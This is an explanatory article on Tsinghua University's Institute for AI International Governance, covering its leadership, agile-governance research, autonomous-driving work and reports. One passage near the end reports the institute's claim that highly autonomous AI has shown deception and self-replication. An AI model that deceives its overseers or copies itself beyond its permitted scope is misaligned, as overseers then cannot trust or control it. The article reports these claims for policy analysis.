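# Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance

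## What is the institute, and how did it begin?

The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) is a policy research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It studies AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and voluntary commitments through which governments, companies and international bodies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Its researchers write reports and academic papers, and since 2020 the institute has hosted or co-hosted a yearly conference, the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum.

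According to I-AIIG's own overview, Tsinghua approved the institute in April 2020 as a "university-level" body, a rank that in Chinese universities means it belongs to the university as a whole and not to one school or department. Xue Lan, a scholar of science and technology policy, heads it. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, chairs its academic committee.

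According to the same overview, I-AIIG aims to make Tsinghua more influential among scholars around the world and a leader in policy, and to give "intellectual support" to China's role in global AI governance. Any university institute wants academic influence, but I-AIIG also openly offers its support to China's diplomacy. An institute with that aim can still do good scholarship, but the aim is a reason not to treat it as a neutral observer of Chinese policy.

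*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), an outside study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the institute's work in broadly similar terms: making recommendations for AI governance inside China, analysing what other countries are doing and organising international conferences. A good part of the work therefore concerns China's own rules, although the institute's name refers only to international governance.

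I-AIIG also claims "close partnerships" with the Technical University of Munich, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the United Nations Development Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, among others. The link to the UN Development Programme, at least, dates from the institute's first year, when the programme supported the first Forum.

### Why 2020?

The overview gives no reason for the timing, but the circumstances suggest several.

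In 2017, the Chinese government issued a national plan for AI, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister with ties to the institute, said in Paris in 2025 that the plan already called for AI to be safe, controllable and sustainable. Her remarks appear in *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), a write-up by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The state had committed itself on paper to controlling the technology it was promoting, but the methods for doing so still had to be worked out.

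Pandaily's report on the first Forum, *UNDP Supports Tsinghua University in Organizing Global Dialogue on AI Cooperation*, noted that governments, non-governmental organisations, academic associations and private companies had all published lists of AI principles by the end of 2020. Fu Ying had led the drafting of one such list by 2019. Such principles are easy to write, but a declaration that AI should be controllable doesn't specify who checks, by what test, or what happens to a company that fails.

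By the summer of 2020, people in China were asking those questions in public. Chen (2020), reporting for the magazine *Xinmin Weekly* on that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, described scientists, executives, officials, lawyers and ethicists trading proposals on legislation, ethical norms and technical standards for putting governance principles into practice. John Hopcroft, a Turing Award winner from Cornell, argued there that AI would become as ordinary as the power grid or the telephone network, so engineers had to secure it against failure and attack. Chen's article is not about I-AIIG, which was then three months old, but it shows that the institute's subject was already attracting public interest.

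The pandemic made the subject more pressing. When Tsinghua University (2020) announced the opening of the first Forum that December, it cited the use of AI in diagnosis, contact tracing and facial recognition during the outbreak, and the wider concerns about benefits and risks that these uses had raised.

Tsinghua also already had most of what the institute needed, including a school of public policy, a centre for science and technology policy, some of China's best-known computer scientists and, in CISS, a group already talking to Americans about AI and security. I-AIIG brought these people together under one name. Singer and colleagues add that the university has had an international outlook since its founding, which owed much to American educational influence, and that it has maintained a wide network of foreign partners.

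In interviews years later, Xue made his own case for treating AI as a special problem of government. In 2026 he told the podcast host Kaiser Kuo, in *Agile Governance*, that AI differs from other new technologies in its speed and reach. Biotechnology affects certain sectors, he said, but he could think of no area that AI would leave untouched. New frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, now come within months or even weeks of each other. When a regulator works in the usual way, gathering all the evidence, consulting experts and stakeholders, and trying to leave no gaps, the technology has changed by the time the work is done. Xue proposes what he calls agile governance, in which regulators act fast, accept that their rules will be incomplete, and stop treating companies as the enemy.

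He made a similar point to the *People's Daily* in July 2026, in an interview that the newsletter Pekingnology (2026) translated. He said that societies once had decades, sometimes a century, to absorb a new technology, but that one can now arrive "like a tsunami". We cannot assume Xue thought all of this in April 2020, because ChatGPT was still two and a half years away and his examples come from the years since. But the underlying worry, that careful law-making is too slow for fast technology, is a natural one for someone with his career.

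### The people who run it

Xue is a public policy scholar, not a computer scientist. According to the biography on Schwarzman College's *Lan Xue* page, he received a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University as an assistant professor, and returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua. From 2000 to 2018 he was associate dean and then dean of its School of Public Policy and Management. He studies innovation policy, crisis management and global governance, and has won prizes for management science, science policy and innovation.

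He is also dean of Schwarzman College, a master's programme at Tsinghua that takes about 80 percent of its students from outside China, according to Singer and colleagues. He directs the university's centre for science and technology policy and co-directs an institute on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. He holds an adjunct professorship at Carnegie Mellon and a non-resident fellowship at the Brookings Institution in Washington, and he advises the Chinese government. He can therefore give I-AIIG only part of his time, which makes the vice deans more important than their titles suggest.

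There are two of them. Liang Zheng comes from Xue's field. According to I-AIIG's Chinese site, he is a professor in the School of Public Policy and Management and Xue's deputy at the science and technology policy centre. He also does a good deal of the institute's public work. In April 2026, I-AIIG reported that he had led a delegation to the company Leju Robotics. That August, he was one of two professors who lectured on AI ethics to more than 300 entrants in an international competition.

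Xiao Qian, vice dean of I-AIIG, has a background in diplomacy. According to her CISS biography, *XIAO Qian*, she worked at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and at the Chinese embassies in Russia and the UK from 2003 to 2014, rising from third secretary to first secretary. In 2015 she moved to the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. She now also runs Tsinghua's Office of International Affairs and is a deputy director of CISS.

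In its first year, the institute also had a more senior diplomat, Fu Ying, as honorary dean, according to Tsinghua University's announcement of the 2020 Forum. I-AIIG's current leadership page lists a dean and two vice deans but no honorary post. Fu has continued to work on AI through CISS.

Yao gives the institute its scientific standing. He chairs its academic committee and also leads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which runs an undergraduate course called the Yao Class. Graduates of the course have gone on to some of China's leading AI start-ups and research institutions. Singer and colleagues count Yao among the most outspoken people in China on severe risks from AI.

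### How big is it?

The institute's staff is hard to count because many of the people on its lists have their main job elsewhere. I-AIIG refers to "resident and nonresident" researchers and to "industry heavyweights".

I-AIIG's *Academic Committee* page lists more than eight eminent people. Besides Yao, they include Zhang Bo, who was director of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2020; Ya-Qin Zhang, who founded another Tsinghua institute; and one well-known foreigner, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Such a committee gives the institute authority and contacts, but its members do not necessarily work there.

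The same caution applies to the research fellows, who also number more than eight. I-AIIG's *Research Fellows* page includes Chen Qi, a professor of international relations and a deputy director of CISS. Junior researchers also tend to hold two posts. Wang Jingyu, an economist who works on global economic governance and AI, is an assistant professor at both the institute and the School of Public Policy and Management, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Jingyu Wang* (2025). A postdoctoral researcher listed on I-AIIG's Chinese site has the same two affiliations. The institute also lists doctoral students. Its *Administration* page lists only four office staff.

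All this suggests a small office with a long list of associates, and a working core that largely overlaps with the public policy school. The Chinese site has also listed a "strategic cooperation and development committee". At one time it sorted the institute's projects into government projects, company projects and research the institute chose itself, so at least some of the work has been done for clients.

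### Other Tsinghua bodies with similar names

Tsinghua has a confusing number of AI institutes, and the same people turn up in several of them.

I-AIIG is most closely related to the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy, which covers science and technology policy in general. Xue directs that institute with Liang as a deputy, and the two are also dean and vice dean of I-AIIG, so it is reasonable to see I-AIIG as an extension of the older institute's work to AI.

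The Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) is easy to confuse with I-AIIG because Tsinghua set it up in the same year and gave it a similar name, but its purpose is quite different. Xinhua's *Tsinghua University establishes institute for AI industry research* (2020) gives its goals as making breakthroughs in core AI technologies, training talent and upgrading industry. AIR's *Research Team* page lists scientists working on language processing, health care and drug discovery. The main link between the two institutes is Ya-Qin Zhang, AIR's founding dean, who sits on I-AIIG's academic committee.

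The College of AI, a teaching and research college with Yao as its first dean, is also a technical body. A People's Daily Online notice listed its two priorities: the basic theory and architecture of AI, and "AI + X", the application of AI to other disciplines. Tsinghua founded the Institute for Intelligent Society Governance in 2021. ICANNWiki's entry on the institute describes work on how AI changes the way societies govern themselves. This is close to I-AIIG's subject but lacks the international side.

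Of these bodies, CISS is the one whose work most often overlaps with I-AIIG's. CISS dates its founding to 7 November 2018 and describes itself as a think tank on international security and strategy. It studies AI alongside relations with the United States, Russia and Europe. Singer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Fu Ying leads it, but CISS's staff list has Da Wei, a professor of international relations, as director. Xiao Qian and Chen Qi belong to both bodies, and Xue sits on one of CISS's committees.

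CISS and the Brookings Institution have held a dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019, with 14 rounds by August 2026. It is a track II dialogue, a meeting of experts from different countries who do not formally represent their governments, unlike official (track I) diplomacy. This lets participants try out ideas without committing anyone to them, and the best-placed participants then take those ideas home. The dialogue belongs to CISS, not I-AIIG, but the two share a vice dean and can be hard for outsiders to tell apart.

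### One Chinese word, and an institute that I-AIIG is not

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", an ambiguity that affects the translation of almost everything the institute publishes. It becomes "security" in the English name of CISS, but "safety" in that of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that appeared in February 2025.

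English speakers in AI policy usually distinguish safety from security. Safety covers harm from accidents, misuse or loss of control, and security concerns attackers or the state. A Chinese text that calls for AI *anquan* could mean any of these. It could also mean censorship, since China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to carry out what Singer and colleagues translate as "safety/security" evaluations, which mainly check for politically sensitive content. A reader who sees "AI safety" in an English version of a Chinese document should therefore ask what harm the writer had in mind before concluding anything from the phrase.

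Word order matters too. CnAISDA's Chinese name puts development before *anquan*, and the English name puts safety first.

CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that studies and works to reduce risks from AI. Britain and the United States announced the first such institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and both institutes went on to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. I-AIIG is older than all of these bodies and, unlike them, is a university institute that studies policy. Singer and colleagues list three Chinese institutions that have done substantial work on testing models, all of them outside Tsinghua.

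I-AIIG and CnAISDA are still connected. I-AIIG co-hosted the Paris event where CnAISDA made its public debut, and the association's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. According to CISS, Fu Ying said at the event that China chose a network over a single institute because several ministries, research bodies and companies were already working on the problem and should all be able to take part. Singer and colleagues see another advantage for the government, which did not have to choose one institution over the others.

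In their view, CnAISDA differed from other recent counterparts in its attention to catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale, for instance by helping someone make a dangerous pathogen or by escaping human control. Xue and Yao are more often associated with the term "extreme" risk, after a 2024 article in *Science* that both signed. In his 2026 interview, Xue divided the dangers of AI into misuse, loss of control and "systemic" risk, by which he meant the effects on society as AI spreads through it. Catastrophic risk in the usual sense covers the worst cases of misuse and loss of control. Much of what I-AIIG studies, from unequal access to AI to how government offices use it, falls well outside that category.

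## What does it research?

I-AIIG's *Research Focus* page sets out three research programmes, each with three areas. The table gives the main question in each area.

| Programme | Area | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and governance | Extreme risks | How should governments manage AI that people might fail to control, and how can scientists from different countries agree on red lines? |
| | Ethics of generative AI | How should developers, deployers, users and regulators share responsibility for what a generative system does? |
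| | Agile governance | How can rules keep up with a technology that changes faster than law-making? |
| International governance | Global arrangements and capacity-building | What international arrangements are emerging, and how can countries short of computing power, data, skills and institutions acquire them? |
| | Open source and standards | How do openly shared models and technical standards affect the spread of AI, and who answers for the results? |
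| | Measurable governance | Which indicators would show whether AI governance works? |
| Industry and applications | AI industries | How do AI companies grow in the main innovation hubs, and what do they sell? |
| | Industrial innovation | How does AI change other industries, and does it spread in the way earlier technologies did? |
| | Autonomous driving | When software drives, how can a country assure safety, settle liability and win public trust? |

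The agenda is broad for a small institute, and I-AIIG documents its work better in some areas than in others. For ethics, it cites peer-reviewed work on extreme risks, the subject of the *Science* article that Xue and Yao co-authored in 2024. For the other two programmes, it claims "theoretical frameworks" and "systematic insights" but names no publications. The agenda therefore shows what the institute wants to study more than what it has found. Xue's book on AI governance is organised similarly, with chapters on ethics, safety, industry and sustainable development.

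### Agile governance

Xue is best known for the idea of agile governance, though he did not coin the term. Hua, in *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China*, traces it to a white paper that the World Economic Forum published in January 2018. In June 2019, ten months before I-AIIG existed, an expert group under China's science ministry made it one of eight principles for governing AI. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), an early survey of national approaches, describes it as possibly the only new principle of the eight. It has since become the dominant framework among Chinese academics who study AI governance, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The OECD also promotes it to its mostly rich member countries in *Why innovation needs smarter governance not just faster tech* (2025).

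Shen, Zhu and Zhang (2024), researchers at the China Automotive Technology Research Center, compare the pace of lawmaking with that of vehicle development in a conference paper also called *Agile Governance*. A Chinese law usually takes three to five years to pass. Carmakers once took 40 to 50 months to bring out a new generation of a vehicle, and now take 12 to 15. By the time a law written for today's self-driving cars passes, carmakers may therefore have brought out two to five newer generations.

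Xue thinks speeding up the legislature would not be enough. Xue, Jia and Zhao (2024) argue in *人工智能敏捷治理实践*, an article in the journal *Chinese Public Administration*, that regulators who work by bureaucratic routine are poorly equipped to deal with uncertainty. They also complain that everyone now favours agility but hardly anyone has explained how to achieve it. They compare how AI businesses develop in different fields and how various countries regulate them, and use this to identify the dimensions on which risks differ. A regulator can then place an industry on those dimensions and look up a suitable combination of policy tools.

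*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* treats this article as the intellectual foundation of China's "classified and graded" approach to regulation, which may overstate its role. Xue and his co-authors say that reformers were already turning to classification, so they were at least partly putting existing practice in order. Their method sorts AI by the characteristics of each industry, which works well enough for a medical scanner or a delivery robot but is hard to apply to a frontier model, because it can be used in any industry.

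One of the tools is to write rules in layers, so that the general rules can stay the same while the detailed ones change. In a speech published in July 2026 as *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, Xue described China's rules as layered in roughly this way: a revised Cybersecurity Law that now covers AI, separate regulations on generative AI and on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and similar material), and technical standards.

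Another idea is that regulators should guide companies before punishing them, which Shen and colleagues call "fast process and light force". The regulator tells companies early what it thinks of a new product, so that they can adjust before investing too much. It keeps its first interventions mild and experimental because it may be wrong.

The institute also studies regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under supervision and within set limits, with some of the usual rules relaxed. Financial regulators developed the idea. Lü, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *静态到敏捷*, compared AI sandboxes in nine countries and found that governments were still experimenting with the design and differed on basics such as the legal authority for a sandbox and what it may cover. Huang and Qin (2026), in *技术平权视角下适应新业态发展的新型监管方式研究*, report that the outline of China's 15th Five-Year Plan is the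 first to propose sandboxes for emerging industries. The outline pairs them with "trigger-based" regulation, which Huang and Qin propose using once an industry has matured and its risks are better known.

### Do flexible rules bind?

A flexible rule may not bind anyone. A company that expects the rule to change next year has a reason to wait instead of complying, and guidance only works if companies expect a penalty for ignoring it. Shen and colleagues write that regulators of autonomous vehicles depend on industry for knowledge more than regulators of ordinary cars do, and they see this as a reason to cooperate. But that dependence can also lead to companies writing their own rules.

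When Kuo asked how agile governance differed from deregulation, Xue answered that the aim was still to govern and only the method changed. In his July speech he wanted auditing, certification and liability rules to turn values such as fairness from slogans into "measurable and enforceable technical requirements". On this account, agile governance concerns how quickly and in what order rules are introduced, and some of them can be as binding as any other law. That seems a fair answer to the charge that agile governance is deregulation under another name, but it doesn't explain what happens when a regulator has to punish a company it has been treating as a partner.

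Chinese practice supports the critics less than one might expect. Liu and Yang (2025) analysed Chinese AI policy texts from 2017 to 2024 in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径* and found that hard law dominated. They argued that softer constraints were too weak. China has clearly not relied on advice alone, although counting texts can't show how strictly officials enforce them.

The scope of the hard law matters more. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites legal scholars who find that China's binding AI rules share an emphasis on content safety. As of November 2025, Chinese policy addressed catastrophic risk from frontier AI only in non-binding documents. The objection is strongest here. Agile governance works by trial and correction, which suits mistakes that a regulator can notice and fix. If the first serious mistake could be a catastrophe, a regulator needs some firm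 limits in place beforehand. The institute's work on red lines might supply those limits, but I-AIIG lists it as a separate area and doesn't explain how it fits with agile governance.

Companies may have the opposite fear, that agile rules will be too strict and come without warning. Kuo asked whether China's 2021 crackdown on its technology companies was a failure of the model or "agility of a different kind". A government that can relax a rule quickly can usually tighten it quickly too. Ling and Ma (2025), in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, find "partner-type" regulation in both China and Britain, and contrast it with a paternal European Union and an American "night watchman". But a British company can take a dispute with its regulator to courts that are independent of the government, and a Chinese company can't count on that.

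### Autonomous driving

In 2026, I-AIIG's home page displayed Liang's remark that "in China we define AI as an enabler to improve existing industry". The institute has chosen autonomous driving as the representative case for its programme on industry. The case is well suited to studying agile governance because the technology changes quickly and its failures can kill people.

Shen and colleagues point out that Chinese traffic law assumes a human driver, so it is unclear who pays when a car crashes with its automated driving system switched on, or whether the system needs a driving licence. They name twelve national ministries and agencies with some responsibility for automated driving.

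In his July speech, Xue used examples from driving to argue that good technology does not spread by itself. On a research trip to the United States, officials at the California Public Utilities Commission told him that driverless lorries were technically ready for long motorway journeys, but that they did not expect rapid adoption because the drivers' unions were opposed. He also said that the early motor car remained a toy for the rich until it had suitable roads, petrol stations, insurance, licences and traffic lights, and argued that AI still lacks the equivalents.

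The comparison is persuasive about what a new technology needs, but it fits poorly with the case for agile governance. The institutions around the car took decades to form, and many people died on the roads in the meantime. Xue usually argues that we will not have decades to build institutions for AI.

The institute has taken the subject of autonomous driving to Geneva twice, to the yearly forum of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital technology. I-AIIG's *WSIS+20 Side Event "Driving the Future"* (2025) describes a session on 11 July 2025, which the institute hosted with Globethics, a Swiss foundation, and an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. *Driving the Future* (2025), a listing by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a plan to discuss how companies could turn the technology into a business, then compare regulation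 in China, the United States and Europe. The speakers included engineers from Waymo, an American robotaxi company, and Apollo, the driving arm of China's Baidu.

Ya-Qin Zhang predicted there that "level 4" cars, which need no human driver within set conditions, could be widely used within five years. Zhang is a distinguished engineer, but the ITU also lists him as a former president of Baidu and chairman of the Apollo alliance, so he was not a disinterested forecaster. Jean Todt, the UN's special envoy for road safety, asked that poorer countries not be forgotten.

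That afternoon the institute's guests met again behind closed doors. Waymo, Volkswagen, the Chinese carmaker Changan and the start-up DeepRoute.ai all sent people, as did two standards organisations and China's Ministry of Public Security. I-AIIG reports only that they exchanged views. The meeting is a fair example of agile governance, because the people who write the rules sat down with the companies that will have to follow them. It also shows a weakness of the approach, since I-AIIG mentions no group that speaks for passengers or pedestrians.

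In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted new global rules for automated driving. According to UN News (2026), the rules set common safety requirements and a shared method of checking that vehicles meet them. Manufacturers must also run safety management systems and have them audited. On 16 June China's industry ministry published three draft mandatory standards for vehicles, including one on the safety of automated driving. SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026), a European report on Chinese standard-setting, describes these developments as a shift from technical recommendations to enforceable certification.

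Xue's side sees this as how the method should work, with light rules while the technology is young and firm ones later. A critic could reply that the binding part looks much like ordinary regulation, though the ministry did move fast, allowing only eight days for public comment. That is enough time for a carmaker that has a legal department and was invited to the relevant workshops, but anyone else would struggle to read a technical standard and object to it so quickly.

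The 2026 session in Geneva, on 10 July, was about putting the UN rules into practice. I-AIIG (2026) reports that Xue called carrying them out the real challenge. He said countries need compatible tests and ways of accepting each other's results from simulators, test tracks and public roads. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua, said the UN rules set a common minimum and leave each country free to keep its own approach above it. Li Boxun of Infinigence AI, a computing company, said that safety could not rest on companies' own claims and needed independent evaluation.

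The ITU's *Safe at Scale* (2026) lists the session at 45 minutes, and I-AIIG's account names eleven speakers and moderators. That leaves about four minutes each, too little time to present research. Such events are useful for bringing the right people together and may well inform the institute's studies, but they don't replace published findings on how to make driverless cars safe.

### Open-source models and standards

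The institute's researchers study how open-source AI models affect transparency, accountability and the spread of AI across borders. In AI, "open-source" is often used loosely to describe models that their developers publish for anyone to download, run and alter.

In April 2024, Xue told a conference that China had more than 130 large language models, but that many were products of "encapsulation", as Geopolitechs' *Most LLMs in China are encapsulated* (2024) translates it. In encapsulation, a company builds its own product around an existing model. Open models make this easy, so they can spread the use of AI widely without spreading the ability to build it. China's position has changed a good deal since then. By 2026, Kuo was asking Xue about the "DeepSeek moment", named after the Chinese company whose open models had startled the industry the year before.

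Open models are a particular problem for agile governance, which depends on regulators and companies staying in touch so that a problem in one month can lead to a correction in the next. Once a developer has released an open model, it can't recall the copies and may not know who has them, so it can't do much about problems that regulators raise later.

Technical standards may help because they can apply to whoever puts a model to use. Liang is well placed to study them, as an economist whose main research subjects include standardisation and intellectual property, according to the ITU's 2025 listing. Xue has compared standards for calling on AI models to traffic signals, since both let independent parties coordinate without negotiating each time. At the 2026 session in Geneva, William Gouse of SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles, argued that voluntary standards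 and regulation should work together. Standards can also start as recommendations and become compulsory later, as in the Chinese drafts on driving, so they suit a regulator who wants to begin gently. This is still one of the less developed parts of the institute's agenda. I-AIIG sets out the questions on open source at some length but lists no findings.

### What the empirical papers study

The papers that the institute displays most prominently are about how governments use AI and what citizens think of it. In October 2026, I-AIIG's home page still featured three such papers, all from 2024. This subject is not among the nine areas, although a study of differences between countries is relevant to capacity-building.

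*The decision-making by citizens* (2024) examines whether people would still contact a government office to ask for a service, seek advice or complain if software was going to answer. Nearly all of China's provincial and prefectural governments already had chatbots on their websites. The researchers ran a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge invented situations that differ in several respects at once, so that researchers can separate the effect of each. The 763 participants made six judgements each, 4,578 in total. The situations differed in who or what would reply, and in other respects such as the channel, the purpose of the contact and the urgency of the matter.

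People were much less willing to make contact when AI would answer instead of a human. They disliked systems that learn from data, such as large language models, even more than older chatbots that follow fixed "if-then" rules. Changing the other features of the situation hardly helped. The paper recommends that governments use AI to assist human staff rather than replace them.

Young, highly educated people were the least willing of all, although Xue said in his July speech that surveys find younger and better educated Chinese people more open to AI or more positive about it. Both findings can be true, because someone can enjoy using AI and still want a person to read their complaint. If so, surveys of general enthusiasm for AI are a poor guide to whether people will accept it in government. If an office receives fewer complaints after installing a chatbot, that may also be because people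 are less willing to complain to one. The experiment measured what people said about imaginary cases, so the effect in real life could be smaller, and it may have changed as people have grown used to chatbots.

*What does the public think about artificial intelligence?* (2024) analyzes 114,393 comments from Chinese social platforms, 40,618 from before the launch of ChatGPT and 73,775 from after. The researchers used a program to find groups of words that often occur together, then sorted the topics by hand. ChatGPT raised both hopes and fears, and turned attention to competition between nations. The researchers found most of the discussion contradictory, abstract and prone to grand statements. They concluded that the public lacks channels for taking part in AI governance and struggles to say anything policymakers could use.

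The point about channels matters for agile governance, which is meant to involve many parties but in practice mainly involves companies. The judgement of the public seems harsher than the evidence supports. People who comment on social media don't represent the whole country, Chinese platforms remove some of their comments, and few people make practical policy proposals in a comment thread. A better test would be to ask people about a specific decision that affects them.

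*Exploring cross-national divide in government adoption of artificial intelligence* (2024) examines why some governments have taken up AI much more than others. It illustrates the gap with an index of 181 countries' readiness for AI in government, on which the United States scored 85 and Afghanistan 13. The researchers trained decision-tree models on national statistics and used a technique called SHAP to estimate how much each factor contributed to a model's predictions. Internet use and security mattered, as did national income, median age, government spending, the rule of law and control of corruption. Some factors had little influence up to a certain level and much more beyond it, while the effect of others reversed.

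If the results hold, a poor country needs more than computers, because a government that regulates badly and tolerates corruption will probably gain little from them. But good internet connections, older populations and effective governments tend to occur together in rich countries, so a model that predicts well can still be wrong about how much each factor matters. It also can't show that changing any one factor would lead a government to adopt more AI.

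All three papers belong to public administration. They draw their theories from research on how citizens approach officials and how organisations adopt new technology, and use machine learning only to analyse data. Other work from the institute is similar. *中国式治理现代化视域下的人工智能治理* (Zhang, Zeng and Liu, 2023), which lists I-AIIG as an affiliation for two of its three authors, treats AI governance as one part of the modernisation of the Chinese state. The institute is therefore well equipped to study why a ministry adopts a chatbot or why a rule fails in practice. It is less equipped to find out whether a frontier model can assist a cyberattack or evade human control, and for that it has to rely on computer scientists such as Yao, or on laboratories elsewhere.

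## What do its reports say and recommend?

I-AIIG's *Annual Reports* page lists one document, a report on 2020 to 2022 that the institute posted in May 2024. Its review of 2025, listed under *Research Reports*, covers the year in AI around the world rather than I-AIIG's own money, staff and projects. Most of the other research reports are write-ups of the Forum. The institute makes its own arguments mainly in four reports, one from 2021 and three from 2025.

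### AI and COVID-19

In early 2021, when China had largely suppressed COVID-19, the institute set out to explain how AI had helped. *AI in the War against Covid-19 in China* (2021) credits the success to an arrangement it calls "integrative coordination governance". Under this arrangement, officials keep the power to decide, while technology companies and non-governmental organisations propose solutions beforehand and do much of the technical work afterwards.

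The fullest example is the health code, a pass on people's phones that officials used to control movement. According to I-AIIG, the idea came from a group chat at Alipay, a Chinese payments platform. Around 28 January 2020 a member of the team suggested replacing manual temperature checks in subway stations with online reporting, and the team launched a prototype on 31 January. On 4 February the government of Yuhang, a district of Hangzhou, called for a digital way to control the epidemic, and it launched the code the next day. Hangzhou launched its own on 11 February. The provincial government and the State Council, China's cabinet, then promoted the code.

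The office of the Communist Party committee in Yuhang linked the officials to Alibaba's engineers. I-AIIG calls such an office a "hub unit" and thinks the arrangement needs these hubs, a large AI industry and a government used to working with that industry. The companies also had technology they could adapt. Megvii and SenseTime, which specialise in face recognition, modified their software to measure body temperature in stations and airports. CSET, an American research centre at Georgetown University, likewise reported in *China's Use of AI in Its COVID-19 Response* that Chinese companies of all sizes had developed or retooled AI systems to control the epidemic.

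I-AIIG says openly that the companies volunteered because they need goodwill from the public and from officials. They depend on personal data, and the government can close a new line of business at any time, as it did with a car-pooling service run by Didi. This explanation is convincing, but it is hard to reconcile with the institute's praise for "mutual trust" between the two sides, because it implies that fear for their business made the companies' participation less than fully voluntary.

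The evidence for the role of AI is thinner than the title suggests. One case is a testing method Beijing used in June 2020. Five people shared a test kit, and health workers tested them separately only if the shared test came back positive. I-AIIG presents this as "algorithmic thinking", but the method, though useful, needs no AI. I-AIIG also says it multiplies testing capacity by five, which is the upper limit. If each person has a chance *p* of carrying the virus, independently of the others, a group of five needs on average 1 + 5(1 − (1 − *p*)⁵) tests. When one person in a hundred has the virus, that is about 1.25 tests, a fourfold gain. At one in twenty, the gain is little more than twofold.

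The cases also can't support the larger claim that this arrangement brought the epidemic under control. I-AIIG mentions the lockdown of Wuhan only to date the start of the companies' work, and it doesn't compare China with any country that had no such arrangement. Many of its cases come from Chinese media or from the companies themselves, including accounts by Alibaba's research centre and SenseTime.

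The institute also said little about harm. It didn't ask what happened to people whose health code was wrong. It listed removing false posts and closing social media accounts among the tasks companies did well, without asking who decided what was false. It discussed privacy mainly as a reason for companies to seek trust, and suggested that the temperature cameras had proved the value of collecting data on people's faces.

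### From using AI to controlling it

By 2025 the institute's reports had shifted in focus from how a government can use AI to how governments can control it. The earlier subject continued in a series of books on AI in finance, education, government services and cars, which Xiao Qian helped launch that July.

Xue presented a report called *From Consensus to Action* at the same event, part of the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. It is not in the list of English research reports, which goes from the 2024 Forum to two reports of November 2025. According to I-AIIG's account, *Forum on "Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence"* (2025), the report recommended building "human-centred" values into AI governance, with attention to development, security and fairness. It also called for agile rules, more inclusive international networks and "security zones" for cooperation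 between major countries. The last phrase probably means subjects on which rivals can safely work together, since *anquan* can be translated as either "safety" or "security".

The report was cautiously hopeful. I-AIIG saw a shift from theory to action, though it warned that consensus was fragile, enforcement weak and execution uneven. Four months later, I-AIIG's *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025) was much more pessimistic. It is a ten-page overview of the year, dated from Melbourne, where the Forum met that November.

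### The overview's account of AI in 2025

I-AIIG calls 2025 the year large models became agents, systems that can plan a task, carry it out over many steps and correct themselves along the way, such as when planning a whole trip or building a website. More autonomy brings a greater risk of losing control, and the institute writes that highly autonomous AI has already shown tendencies towards deception and self-replication. It regards keeping such systems both capable and under human control as one of the main current challenges.

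The overview makes this serious claim without footnotes or a reference list. Researchers had published experiments on both kinds of behaviour by then, often in settings designed to provoke it. A reader can't tell whether I-AIIG means those experiments or something worse. The overview is also a little imprecise on technical detail, giving OpenAI's AgentKit as an example of a large model when it is a set of tools for building agents.

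The institute then describes AI's move into the physical world. Some leading scientists had turned to "world models", which learn how a scene will change or what forces act on an object, instead of predicting the next piece of text. I-AIIG says they did so because training ever larger models on text had begun to bring diminishing returns. It gives no figures for this, and language models have kept improving quickly since. Its claims about "embodied" AI, meaning AI that acts through a machine such as a robot or a car, are better supported. Humanoid robots were in limited use outside the laboratory, and driverless cars were close to large-scale commercial use. I-AIIG asks how to make such machines reliable in surroundings their designers did not foresee, and again raises the question of liability.

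In its section on infrastructure, the institute argues that electricity and computing power limit each other. Companies and governments compete for chips and build more data centres, which use more electricity. Scarce electricity makes computing more expensive and restricts where they can build. The institute concludes that this double bottleneck now matters more for the use of AI than model performance alone. The mechanism is plausible, but a claim about which factor matters more needs data on both, and the section's only figure is that the world's computing power had entered the range of 10²¹ operations per second.

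I-AIIG cites DeepSeek as an example of how free access to open models helps small companies and reduces the dominance of a few technology giants. It adds that the risk of misuse has risen significantly and that disputes over licences and data privacy have become frequent, but it gives no examples of misuse or disputes. It also warns that errors and a lack of trust are holding AI back in specialised work such as medicine, where a wrong diagnosis can do serious harm, and calls for standards suited to each use.

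### "Superficial prosperity"

The overview's main conclusion is that AI governance in 2025 showed "superficial prosperity". Governments and experts held many meetings and issued many statements, but I-AIIG thinks these had little effect and created "an illusion of action".

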